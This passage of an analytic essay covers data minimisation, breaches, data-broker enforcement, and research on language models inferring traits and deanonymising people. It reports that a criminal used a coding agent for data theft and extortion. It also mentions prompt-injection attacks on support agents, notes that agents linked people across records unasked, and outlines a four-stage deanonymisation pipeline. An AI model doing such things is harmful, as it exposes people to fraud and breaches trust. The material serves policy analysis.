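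The result was fragile from the start. In a note published by the data-breach blogger Dissent (2010) in *Recommended*, Romanosky explained that data up to 2006 had shown no significant effect. Later studies disagree about whether there is an effect. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, also found less identity theft from 2005 to 2010, but over the whole period from 2005 to 2019 they found no significant change in identity theft and no fall in the number or size of breaches.

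The finding on breaches is weaker evidence against the laws than it looks. Romanosky and colleagues had warned that counts of reported breaches can't show whether the laws reduce breaches, because the laws force companies to disclose breaches that would otherwise have stayed secret, and this extra disclosure could hide a real fall. The finding on identity theft is harder to dismiss, although breach letters might also prompt people to report thefts they would once have ignored.

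Differences between the laws may explain some of the disagreement. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared each state that adopted a provision with a mix of states that had not, weighted to resemble it before adoption. A basic duty to notify customers reduced reports of identity theft by about 3% to 5%. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator reduced them by about 10%, and so did extending the law to encrypted data.

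Reports of identity theft rose by about 5% where states made companies send letters even about breaches the companies judged to be low-risk. This provision may have backfired because people who receive too many letters stop reading them, as critics of the laws had warned. Or the letters may have led more people to check their accounts and report what they found, in which case the provision increased reporting rather than theft.

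Kesari's results suggest that rules making companies accountable to a regulator work better than rules that leave customers to protect themselves. These studies provide only indirect evidence about minimisation because none of them tested a requirement to delete data. They measure the effects of requiring companies to disclose data breaches, and companies can respond by encrypting data, guarding it or deleting it.

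### Why a leak is hard to undo

If a pharmacy's sales are steady, deleting orders after two years instead of ten leaves four-fifths fewer orders for a thief to copy. But neither short retention nor better security can retrieve the copies that criminals already have.

How much this matters depends on how long the data stays useful. Suppose that every year there is a 10% chance that somebody steals Carol's date of birth from one company or another. After ten years, there is a 65% chance that criminals have it. If stricter rules then halve the yearly risk, the chance after another ten years is 79% instead of 88%. Now take a fact that is useful for only a year, such as the drug she ordered most recently. The chance that criminals have a current copy falls from 10% to 5% within the first year. (These figures are invented.)

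Minimisation therefore works more quickly on temporary facts than on permanent ones. Bian and colleagues say that fraud depends heavily on current data, such as recent transactions, working passwords and live location. Manipulation probably depends on it even more, since a message about Thursday's meeting with an estate lawyer is useless on Friday.

Some evidence suggests that criminals use data from large breaches quickly. In *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*, Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026) combined records of US breaches with surveys that included 41,091 victims of identity theft between 2008 and 2021. They found a significant rise in identity theft after very large breaches once they allowed one to two months for victims to discover it. But the surveys took place in only six of those years, and the researchers filled the gaps by drawing a smooth line between them.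 Monthly estimates made this way can't show a sudden jump, so the timing is uncertain.

Alkarmi and colleagues also estimated what three breaches cost the victims of the resulting identity theft, including lost time and medical bills. Even the low estimates were 5 times what the payment company Heartland paid in settlements over its 2009 breach and 16 times what the retailer Target paid over its 2013 breach. For the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, the estimates ranged from $264 million to $1.72 billion, compared with a settlement of up to $700 million. That breach exposed 147 million people, so the average cost was only about $2 to $12 per person.

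The researchers see this as a sign of saturation. They think criminals already had so many records by 2017 that another batch added little. If they are right, minimisation by a single company is less useful, because the records it protects may already be for sale from another organisation's breach. In the formula, *s* is high for facts many organisations hold, such as names, addresses and dates of birth. It should be much lower for facts only one organisation holds, such as a customer's balance or her last conversation with the support desk.

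Old leaks could also become more useful to fraudsters as AI improves. A stolen file with Carol's phone number and a drug she took six years ago doesn't reveal much about her life now. But an agent that combined it with an obituary from this spring could identify her as a recent widow and phone her about her medical history. Fraudsters could already do this by hand for a few wealthy targets, but language models reduce the work enough to try it on everyone in the file.

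### The Coinbase breach

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its customer support staff outside the United States to copy customer records. The staff needed access to such records for their work, so the criminals did not have to break into Coinbase's systems. In the preceding months, Coinbase had caught some of these staff through its monitoring as they looked at data without a business reason. It had dismissed them and warned the customers whose records they might have seen.

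The theft affected less than 1% of Coinbase's active monthly users. In a notice to the attorney general of Maine, the company gave the number as 69,461 and dated the start of the breach to December 2024. The stolen data included:

- names, home addresses, phone numbers and email addresses
- the last four digits of Social Security numbers, and partly hidden bank account numbers
- images of passports and driving licences
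- account balances and transaction histories.

The criminals did not get passwords or private keys (the secret codes that control cryptocurrency), so they could not take the money themselves. According to Coinbase, they wanted a list of customers to contact while posing as the company, and they tricked some into sending them cryptocurrency. On 11 May, they also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep the theft quiet. The company refused, offered the same sum for information leading to their arrest, and promised to repay customers who had sent the criminals money. It expected the repayments and other costs to total between $180 million and $400 million.

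Coinbase's forecast comes to about $2,600 to $5,800 for each customer in the stolen file, hundreds of times the cost per person that Alkarmi and colleagues estimate for Equifax. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Coinbase forecast its own costs and the Equifax estimate measures harm to victims. But the Coinbase file was recent, few other organisations held the same facts, and everyone in it owned cryptocurrency, which a criminal could take within minutes and a bank could not recover.

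Each kind of data helped with a different part of the manipulation. The balances showed whom to call first. The transaction histories provided a pretext, such as a suspicious transfer last Tuesday. The last four digits of a Social Security number made the caller sound genuine, since companies use them to check identity. Such calls follow a common pattern described by the FTC, in which scams begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, and persuade people to move their savings to "protect" them. In 2025, Americans reported losing nearly $1 billion to criminals posing as businesses.

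Stricter minimisation could have limited the damage at Coinbase by restricting how much customer data support workers could open, which was the weak point. The company couldn't have shrunk its records very much, because the law requires financial companies to keep a lot of identity data and an exchange needs balances and transaction histories to work. But a system that showed a customer's record only while that customer was asking for help, and hid the balance unless the question concerned it, would have given a bribed employee far less to sell.

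The same reasoning applies to a company that replaces its support staff with AI agents. Attackers can't bribe an agent, but they can try to trick it with planted instructions. The agent may also be able to read records much faster than a person can photograph a screen.

### AI and stolen data

Few data breaches have a public record of the frauds that followed, because victims rarely know where a caller got their details and most companies have no reason to find out. Coinbase is unusual because the criminals posed as the company when they contacted its customers, and it offered to repay the victims. By Coinbase's account, the fraud required only a list of customers and people willing to phone them, not AI.

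Criminals have started to use AI to sort stolen data. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped decide which data to copy, analysed the organisations' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes designed to frighten each victim. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

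This was extortion of organisations, and Anthropic did not describe any later fraud against the people in the files. But a manipulative agent could use the same method on Carol. The agent read private records to find out what the victim feared and could afford, then chose its words to match. If an organisation had deleted its old records, the agent would have had less to threaten it with, though a hospital's current patient files may be enough.

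## The enforcement record on data brokers

From 2008 to 2017, employees of Epsilon, one of the world's largest marketing companies, sold criminals lists of the people most likely to answer a fraudulent letter. Few cases show more clearly how a manipulator can use a broker's data. Regulators have since recorded penalties and data deletions, but these are much harder to connect to any change in manipulation.

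### Lists of likely victims

Epsilon admitted selling data on more than 30 million people to mass-mailing fraud schemes, according to the Justice Department's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*. The schemes' letters told people that they had won a large prize or qualified for an individual psychic service, and asked for a fee. People who paid received nothing of value. Epsilon's staff kept selling to the schemes even though they knew that some of these clients, and others like them, had been arrested and convicted.

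The criminals received only names and addresses, but they were paying for the selection of people likely to respond. According to the Justice Department's *Former Senior Executive and Former Sales Manager Convicted of Selling Data*, Epsilon collected transaction records from its clients, held a database of 100 million US households, and used algorithms to predict who would respond to a given scheme. Some of the data came from honest clients, including charities, and some from other fraudsters. A person who had posted a cheque to a charity could therefore end up on a list for a fake prize draw.

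One fraudster bought nearly 100 lists and took more than $23.7 million from over 218,000 people, about $109 each. More than 12,000 of them paid more than 20 times. The blogger Dissent (2024), in *Former Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data*, recalls that Epsilon promised "Fort Knox" security after a 2011 hack. Its own staff kept selling lists for another six years, which defences against outsiders could not have prevented.

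In 2021, Epsilon accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a charge while the company meets certain conditions. It paid $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims, and by 2024 more than 200,000 victims had received $122 million. In 2024, a jury convicted two former managers, Robert Reger and David Lytle. The Justice Department's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data* gives Reger's sentence as 120 months, and Lytle received 48. In January 2026, both asked a federal appeals court to overturn their convictions, and the judges questioned the conspiracy case against Lytle, as Konieczny (2026) reported in *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions*. Another broker, KBM Group, also admitted selling lists to sweepstakes and astrology schemes, according to Yuma News Now's *Justice Department Files Cases Against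 Marketing Company and Executives*.

These frauds depended on choosing people who were likely to respond, not on clever wording, since the schemes mass-produced their letters. Trials of personalised messages don't measure the effect of this selection. It mattered because each letter costs money. Suppose a letter costs 60 cents and each victim sends $30, so a scheme needs a 2% response rate to break even. The scheme would lose money on a random list with a 0.5% response rate and make money on a broker's list with a 3% rate, so taking away the broker's list would end the fraud.

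Heiding and colleagues' phishing models cost four cents per message. At that cost, the break-even rate would be only 0.13%, and mailing the random list would also be profitable. All of these figures except the four cents are invented. A manipulative agent may therefore lose less without a broker than the Epsilon case suggests, unless mass mailing gets the agent caught.

Prosecutors also relied on fraud law rather than privacy law, so they had to prove that the sellers knew what their clients were doing. A broker that sold the same list to a seemingly legitimate buyer without asking questions would be much harder to convict. A ban on selling sensitive data would not have stopped most of the trade either, because a record of answering prize letters is not sensitive data under laws like Maryland's. A strict purpose rule would have stopped more of it, since people don't give to a charity to help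 a marketing company predict what they will fall for.

### One request to every broker

California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, lets people remove themselves from brokers' files without knowing which brokers have them. It works in five steps.

1. **Registration.** Any company that acted as a data broker in the previous year must register with the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, by 31 January. It pays a fee and discloses which kinds of data it collected and whether it sold any to certain buyers, such as governments or developers of generative AI.
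2. **Request.** Since January 2026, residents have been able to use the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). They prove that they live in California and enter basic details such as a name, date of birth, email address and phone number. They can add a phone's advertising identifier or a car's identification number.
3. **Matching.** The platform turns each detail into a scrambled code. Brokers scramble their own records in the same way and compare the codes, so they can identify only people whose details they already hold.
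4. **Deletion.** Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to collect the requests at least every 45 days, and they have up to another 45 days to act on them. They must delete everything about the person that isn't exempt, including inferences.
5. **Repetition.** Brokers keep just enough data to recognise the person, and must delete anything new they acquire about them every 45 days.

The repetition matters because brokers constantly buy new data, which would soon undo a single deletion. The scope is also wider than California's general right to delete, which covers only data that a business collected from the consumer. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) explains that a law signed in September 2026 will extend the general right in January 2027 to cover data from third parties. A shop that has bought extra facts about a customer will then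 have to delete those as well.

More than 300,000 people had signed up by mid-July, under 1% of California's residents, according to ABC7's *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026). Smalley's *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (2026) reported that the number had passed 600,000 by 24 November, still only about 1.5% of residents. The people who sign up are probably more careful about privacy than those who answer prize letters.

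Carol Dembski can't use the platform because she lives in Maryland. Even if she moved to California, she couldn't use it to erase her late husband's records. Van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let My Data Go* that brokers keep data about people who have died, but the platform handles requests only for the living. A broker with his file could perhaps still infer from it that she is a widow.

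### What the deletion counts measure

By early October 2026, 99% of users had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100 brokers, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). In November, the agency put the average at more than 200 deletions per user, which implies at least 120 million deletions. The platform sends each request to over 660 brokers, but many presumably never had a record of the person, so a figure well below 660 doesn't show that brokers are disobeying.

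All these numbers come from the brokers. For each request, a broker reports that it deleted the record, opted the person out of sale, found the record exempt, or found no record. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, argues that a count of such reports measures what brokers say they did, and "cannot, by itself, measure what is gone". One deletion may cover a full profile or a single field, and a broker need not delete archived copies until it restores or uses them. Tobin writes for a company that sells a privacy app, but his reading of the regulations is careful, and he credits the agency for publishing any figures.

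A broker may also fail to match a person's details. If its file lists them only under an old email address they didn't enter, it can truthfully report that it found no record and go on selling the file.

Independent audits of brokers begin in January 2028 and recur every three years. CalPrivacy proposed detailed rules for the audits in November 2026 and is taking comments until 6 January 2027. Tobin suggests that auditors check a sample of supposedly deleted records against what the broker still holds. This would turn the count into real evidence about *r*, the share of approaches in which a restriction removes the data.

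Journalists are trying a quicker method. In June 2026, The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked readers to request copies of their files from large brokers before processing began, and to ask again afterwards. Comparing the files could reveal data that brokers failed to delete, but only if brokers answer both requests honestly. The readers who volunteer may also not be typical. In mid-November, van Kempen and colleagues still described the platform's effectiveness as unknown.

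### The exemption for public information

The platform lets brokers keep data they collected directly from the person, some data already governed by federal credit, banking and health laws, and publicly available information, such as public records. The last exemption matters most for a manipulative agent. California defines publicly available information much as Maryland does.

If Carol lived in Sacramento, a broker would have to delete her grocery purchases and her phone's location history. It could keep the deed to her house and probably the obituary, which are enough to put her on a list of recently widowed homeowners.

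Legislators have reasons for the exemption. Buyers need to know who owns a house, and journalists use public records to check on officials. A law without the exemption might also fail in court. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and marketing use of pharmacy records about doctors' prescriptions, because it violated freedom of speech. Those records weren't public, and a ban on repeating public ones would be harder to defend.

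The usual objection is that compiled facts differ from the same facts scattered across a courthouse, a newspaper and a staff page. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, notes that people can feel violated when a site gathers public facts and makes them easy to find. The work of compiling those facts used to protect brokers' business. If an agent can compile them in a minute, deleting the broker's copy protects people less, however the law treats public records.

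In 2022, California's attorney general concluded that an inference a business makes to profile someone counts as personal information, even if the business drew it from public facts. The opinion concerned people's right to see their data, but the same reasoning should apply to their right to have it deleted. A broker could then keep the deed and the obituary, but not a score that rates Carol as likely to answer a psychic's letter. Of these records, the score is the closest to what Epsilon sold. But a buyer of the public facts could still calculate a new score.

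### Fines for failing to register

A broker that doesn't register never receives the deletion requests, so CalPrivacy has put much of its effort into registration. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists nine companies that the agency penalised under the Delete Act between November 2025 and August 2026. One was SalesIntel Research in Virginia, which agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. That amount equals 182 days at the statutory rate of $200 a day.

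Another of the nine, a Texas reseller called Datamasters, sold lists of people with Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction and other conditions. The agency fined it $45,000 for selling them without registering and barred it from selling Californians' data. A list of people with failing memories would be very useful to a fraudster, but a registered broker could have offered the same one.

Fines for ignoring deletion requests could be much larger. The law sets them at $200 per request per day, so a broker that ignored 600,000 requests would owe $120 million a day. It is unclear how much of this the agency would demand from a small company. Still, the threat gives brokers a strong reason to report deletions but, until someone checks, a weaker reason to make sure they happened.

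CalPrivacy's enforcement division warned in a September 2026 advisory, *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), that it had seen brokers submit incorrect registration information, and that honest mistakes carry the same $200 daily fine as lies. In one of the advisory's hypothetical examples, a broker records which shops people have been near and sells the data to a start-up building a chatbot. The broker would have to consider whether it must declare a sale to an AI developer. If brokers answer truthfully, the registry could become one of the few places to see whether companies that build conversational agents are buying personal data.

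### Tests of whether removal works

Researchers repeatedly found that brokers handled individual requests badly before they began processing requests from the platform. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025) describes access requests sent to all 543 brokers then registered in California. More than 40% of the brokers never replied. In *Privacy Without Remedy*, Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026) read the privacy policies of 522 brokers and found that 9% met every duty to report the requests they receive. They then examined the request process at 250 brokers and found that 43% made it impossible to exercise all the rights in the law.

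A 2025 investigation found 35 data brokers that had told search engines not to list their pages for deleting personal data. By May 2026, after further reporting and pressure from a US senator, only eight still did, according to The Markup's *It's easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026).

In late 2025, Van Kempen and colleagues sent deletion and opt-out requests to every registered broker in the names of two invented people, so that their own names would not reveal the study. Most brokers seemed to comply, but a significant fraction did not, and some demanded proof of identity before an opt-out, which the law forbids. Because the brokers had no data about the invented people, the study could test whether they answered requests properly but not whether they deleted data.

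Consumer Reports came closer to testing removal itself in *Data Defense*, a study with the digital safety organisation Tall Poppy. They evaluated seven paid services, costing $19.99 to $249 a year, that promise to remove people from people-search sites, where anyone can look up a person's address, relatives and phone number. The researchers found 332 listings for 28 participants across 13 sites, then checked again after a week, a month and four months, according to *People-Search Site Removal Services Largely Ineffective* (2024). At each check, every participant still appeared on at least some of the sites.

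*Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (2025) reports that removal services removed 35% of listings on average, while people who opted out by hand removed 70%. Only four participants opted out by hand, so the second figure is rough. The services did save time, but the 2025 work, a larger study, also found them largely ineffective.

Even a 70% removal rate may protect people less than it seems to. The participants had about 12 listings each, so removing 35% leaves about eight, and removing 70% leaves three or four. An agent looking for Carol's address needs only one. In the formula, *r* would be close to zero for any fact that appears in every listing, even with most of the listings gone. The same problem affects California's average of 200 deletions per user, because a fraudster can buy from any broker that still has the record.

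Partial deletion can still help, because the remaining listings may be older or lack a phone number. Each extra search also takes a human fraudster time, but it barely delays an agent that searches every site at once.

### Federal action in the United States

The FTC has dealt with brokers one company at a time. In January 2024, it announced an order barring X-Mode Social, a seller of phone location data, from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and places of worship. It finalised similar orders against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla a year later. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that somebody could once buy a week of data on visits to and from a Planned Parenthood clinic for $160.

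The FTC also settled with General Motors, which had sold drivers' data to two brokers without consent. The brokers turned the data into risk scores for insurers, and some drivers lost their cover or paid more for it. The settlement bars the company from selling individual customers' data for five years. These orders stop individual companies from selling certain data, but a competitor can keep selling similar data until the FTC acts against it too.

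Two newer measures restrict sales abroad. Since June 2024, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act has barred brokers from giving sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to anyone those countries control. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 covers other US companies too, and adds Cuba and Venezuela. For most data, the rule applies only above a set threshold, such as precise location data from more than 1,000 devices, or health or financial data on more than 10,000 people.

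Both measures target espionage and pressure on officials, so they are poorly suited to preventing fraud. A manipulative agent could succeed with the details of 500 rich widows, far fewer than the millions of records a foreign intelligence service wants. The 2024 law has no volume limits, but those in the other measure would allow a sale that small. Neither measure applies to a fraudster in Ohio.

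The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau came closest to restricting the lists that fraudsters want. In December 2024, it proposed treating brokers that sell data on people's income, credit history or debts as credit bureaus, which may supply reports only for purposes the law lists, such as deciding on a loan. It presented the rule as a way to stop sales to scammers, stalkers and spies. The rule would have prevented a broker from selling a list of people behind on their debts to just anyone who wanted to write to them. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying new rules were not necessary or appropriate at the time.

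### Enforcement in Europe

European law covers data brokers but does not treat them as a separate category. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that some legal scholars consider the brokers' business model incompatible with GDPR, but that authorities investigate case by case and struggle to find out what brokers do. Europe has no equivalent of California's broker registry or its single deletion request.

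In December 2024, the French data protection authority fined Kaspr €240,000. Kaspr's browser extension gave customers contact details for people whose LinkedIn profiles they visited, including people who had chosen to hide those details. Few other penalties directly concern the kind of data a spear phisher would look for.

Fines for breaching data minimisation have mostly gone to companies with their own customers. In 2023, the French authority fined the scooter rental company Cityscoot €125,000, partly for recording its scooters' positions every 30 seconds. In the same year, the Irish authority fined TikTok €345 million for several breaches, including making children's accounts public by default. The TikTok case shows that minimisation can limit how much personal data becomes public in the first place by changing default settings.

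In 2024, in a case that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that data minimisation forbids a social network from using all the personal data it has for targeted advertising without limits on time or type. The judgment may matter more than any fine. A company whose sales agent permanently stored every conversation with a customer would face the same objection.

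The EU also restricts manipulation directly. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions. The ban applies if the system impairs their ability to decide, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

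Like El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation, the ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, so a company can't escape it by saying it never meant to distort anyone's choice. But a regulator would have to prove that Carol would not otherwise have bought the annuity, which is difficult, and grief is not among the weaknesses the second ban lists. Data minimisation is easier to enforce because a regulator has to prove only that the agent had data it should not have had, though it is a less direct way to prevent the harm.

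Political advertising shows how strongly a data rule can affect companies. Since October 2025, EU law has allowed advertisers to target online political adverts only with data they collected from the person, with that person's explicit consent to that use. It also bans profiling based on sensitive data such as religion or health. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, which removed untargeted adverts along with targeted ones. The law may not have reduced the manipulation of voters, because the trials of political persuasion suggest that personal data added little to a message's effect, and a chatbot that argues for a policy without payment may not count as an advertisement.

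The EU is still negotiating the definition of personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing GDPR so that data would not count as personal for a company that couldn't reasonably identify the person. This could have exempted some trade in records attached to advertising identifiers instead of names from GDPR. EU governments' negotiating position would drop this change.

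### Whether fewer people are manipulated

Fines, deletions and registrations measure enforcement activity, but none of the studies or official figures on the Delete Act measures how many people are deceived or exploited. CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP)* lists fewer scam messages and a lower risk of targeted fraud among the benefits, and adds that results will vary, but it gives no figures. A Senate report that The Markup cites estimates that consumers have lost more than $20 billion to fraud and identity theft related to breaches at brokers, but that figure doesn't measure how much harm any rule prevented.

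The fall in fraud complaints after Apple's tracking rule comes closest to a measured outcome, but that rule covered most iPhone users at once, while California's platform covers about one resident in 65. Brokers can still learn from everyone else's data how people of a certain age or income respond, so a list like Epsilon's would lose some names but little of its predictive power.

To test whether deletion reduces fraud, researchers could invite a random half of a large group to use the platform, then compare fraud in the two halves. Comparing the platform's users with other Californians would be less reliable, because careful people are more likely to sign up and less likely to be deceived. Suppose that 2% of people lose money to fraud each year and that deletion cuts this by a twentieth, to 1.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 300,000 people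 in each half, even if everyone invited signed up and nobody in the other half did.

In a cheaper experiment, researchers could create several thousand fake identities with working phone numbers and email addresses, get them into brokers' files through loyalty cards and prize draws, and ask the brokers to delete a random half. They could then count the scam calls and messages each half received. This would show whether deletion keeps someone off the lists that fraudsters use, though not how many real people lose money.

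## Tests of how well models rebuild profiles from public traces

Deleting a broker's file on Carol Dembski protects her only if an agent can't assemble the same facts from what she and others have already put online. Researchers have tested two abilities an agent would need for this. One is profile inference, such as working out someone's age or income from their posts. The other is re-identification, which means linking a pseudonymous account or an anonymised record to a named person. A model can succeed at either without the other. For example, it may infer that an anonymous gardener is a widow in her sixties without learning that she is Carol.

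### Inferring traits from posts

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues showed that a language model could infer traits such as location, income and education by reading a person's Reddit posts once. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) explains that an attacker can do this with an existing model by changing only its instructions, without further training.

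In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) reran the method with GPT-4o. It correctly inferred 88.7% of 700 traits of invented Reddit users, and it was right about the age and sex of 208 real users 92.1% of the time. The scoring was lenient, counting an age range as correct if it contained the true age. More elaborate systems have not clearly done better. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a system of four agents, one of which directs the others, and reports 85% to 92% accuracy. When Khan and colleagues ran this system on the real users, it finished only 144 of the 208, mostly failing on people with very long histories.

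A small share of users' posts revealed much of the information about them. Khan and colleagues built a system that cites the posts behind each inference, and for the real users it typically cited about 3% of their posts. A model that saw only the cited posts inferred 51.9% of the traits, compared with 7.5% when it saw the same number of random posts. Deleting the cited posts would therefore protect a person's privacy far more than deleting the same number at random.

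Most of these traits are the same demographic facts that added little to persuasion in the political trials. Profile inference could still help an agent choose targets, such as older people who live alone.

### Linking an account to a name

A manipulative agent that knows Carol's name may look for accounts where she writes more freely under a pseudonym. If she posts in a forum for kidney patients, for example, the agent could learn there what frightens her about her illness, which her staff page doesn't mention.

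Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, first tested the opposite direction, from account to name. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and web addresses. An agent with web search then tried to identify the person. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so 90% of its answers were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. In two smaller tests on Reddit users, it identified 25% to 52% of people, and 72% to 90% of its answers were right.

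To test matching on a larger scale, the researchers built a system that compares accounts in a fixed pool instead of searching the web. It works in four stages:

1. Extract: a model condenses each person's posts into a summary of telling details, such as job, city and interests.
2. Search: software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that are close together when the summaries are similar, and shortlists the closest candidates.
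3. Reason: a model compares the shortlist with the target and picks the best match or none.
4. Calibrate: a model scores how likely each match is to be right, and the attacker discards those below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold raises precision and lowers recall.

Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, their full system found 45.1% of the owners. The search stage alone found 4.4%, and an older method, which scores shared attributes by rarity, found 0.1%.

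The system did much worse when it had less to compare. In one Reddit test, it had to match people's film reviews in a general forum with their reviews in specialist ones, using no other information. It matched 2.8% of users at 99% precision and 8.5% at 90%. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of those who had discussed just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more. In another test, the researchers split users' general comments into two periods at least a year apart, and the system matched the two sets for about a third of users at 99% precision. Posting less, or keeping subjects apart, therefore protects people to some extent.

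### Film ratings, search histories and unrequested matches

The older method comes from a 2008 attack on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with general-purpose agents. They gave an agent two of a person's ratings, with some of the stars changed and the dates shifted by up to three weeks, and asked which of 1,000 anonymous records matched. GPT-5 picked the right record 79.2% of the time, and the classical method did so 56.0% of the time.

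That comparison favours the agents. The classical method reached 60.2% when it allowed for date errors of three weeks, the largest error the researchers had added, while Claude 4.5 scored only 53.3%. With eight ratings, all of them scored at least 97%. More importantly, the agents needed only plain instructions, whereas specialists had to design the original attack.

The researchers also used search histories that AOL released in 2006 without users' names. They chose 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and gave them to an agent with web access. For 10 of them, the agent proposed an identity that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because the researchers had picked promising cases from about 1.6 million, this 25% success rate is not an estimate for ordinary users. But each success linked a name to that person's searches about illness, debt or family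 trouble, which is information a manipulator would want.

Agents sometimes identify people without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave agents two tables of ten people each, with one person in both, and asked ordinary business questions, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 16 of 20 cases in two versions of the test and in 14 of 20 in the third. GPT-5 did so in zero to five cases per version. Small tables made for the purpose are far easier to link than scattered web pages. Even so, a company that promised to keep two sets of records apart could find that its own agent had joined them.

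### What the latest models can do

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested models released up to July 2026. The test covered 822 real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum. For each person, a model wrote an invented interview about using AI at work, based on public facts but without names. The five best of 15 set-ups identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Two of these five used models that anyone can download, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

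Without web access, three downloadable models still identified 15% to 28% of the people using what the models had learned in training. *Frontier models need only one text* (Iyyer, 2026) found a stronger effect with Claude Fable 5.2. Also without web access, it identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews that a machine learning conference had never published. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Its success depended on how much of a person's writing had been in its training data.

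Carol has published almost nothing, so a model is less likely to recognise her style. The journalist Kelsey Piper writes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from unpublished drafts and even from text she wrote in high school. But Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude could not identify people who had never published under their real names.

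The most relevant test for Carol is one in which the agent investigates a known person. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that writes a dossier from sources anyone can query online. It answered intrusive questions about volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts as well as professional investigators did, at an eighteenth of the cost. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, puts the costs at $16 for the agent and nearly $300 for the investigators, and the cost of a full dossier at about $100. The researchers profiled about 140 people, and the 89 who read their dossiers in full rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy. Of those 89, 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them.

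At $100, a dossier is still too expensive for most small frauds. If it raises a fraudster's success rate from 6% to 10%, the invented figures used earlier, the fraud must bring in more than $2,500 per victim for the dossier to pay for itself. That would rule out prize letters like those in the Epsilon case, but not calls to people with large cryptocurrency accounts. If the dossier cost $16, the threshold would be $400.

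### Easy cases and rare matches

Researchers can only check a model's answers about people whose identity they already know, and these people are probably easier to identify than most. Lermen and colleagues point out that Hacker News users who link to their LinkedIn pages may not care much about anonymity. Everyone in Wen and Li's main test had described themselves in public. Wen and Li also tried 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names. They found only 43 consistent matches (3.4%), though they used a weaker model and could not confirm the answers.

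Lermen and colleagues expect recall to be lower for typical users, but argue that the rate of wrong matches should stay about the same. Wen and Li's figures for different occupations fit this. On average, their models confidently and correctly identified 51% of professors and 6% of actors. The figures imply that the models confidently gave a wrong name in about six of every hundred interviews in both groups. Because there were far fewer correct answers for actors, only 48% of the confident answers about them were right, compared with 90% for professors. Carol, who keeps a school's accounts, is probably more like the actors, since many people do that kind of work and few of them have a list of publications.

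Precision also falls when few of the people an attacker looks for have an account in the pool. In the main tests of the four-stage system, everyone did. Let *m* be the share of people who have a matching account, *t* the share of those whom the system matches correctly, and *w* the share of those whom it matches wrongly. Let *f* be the share of people without an account for whom it names one anyway. Then

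precision = *mt* / (*mt* + *mw* + (1 − *m*)*f*).

With invented values of 50% for *t*, 0.5% for *w* and 1% for *f*, precision is 99% if everyone has a matching account. It drops to 33% if one person in a hundred has one, and to 5% if one in a thousand does.

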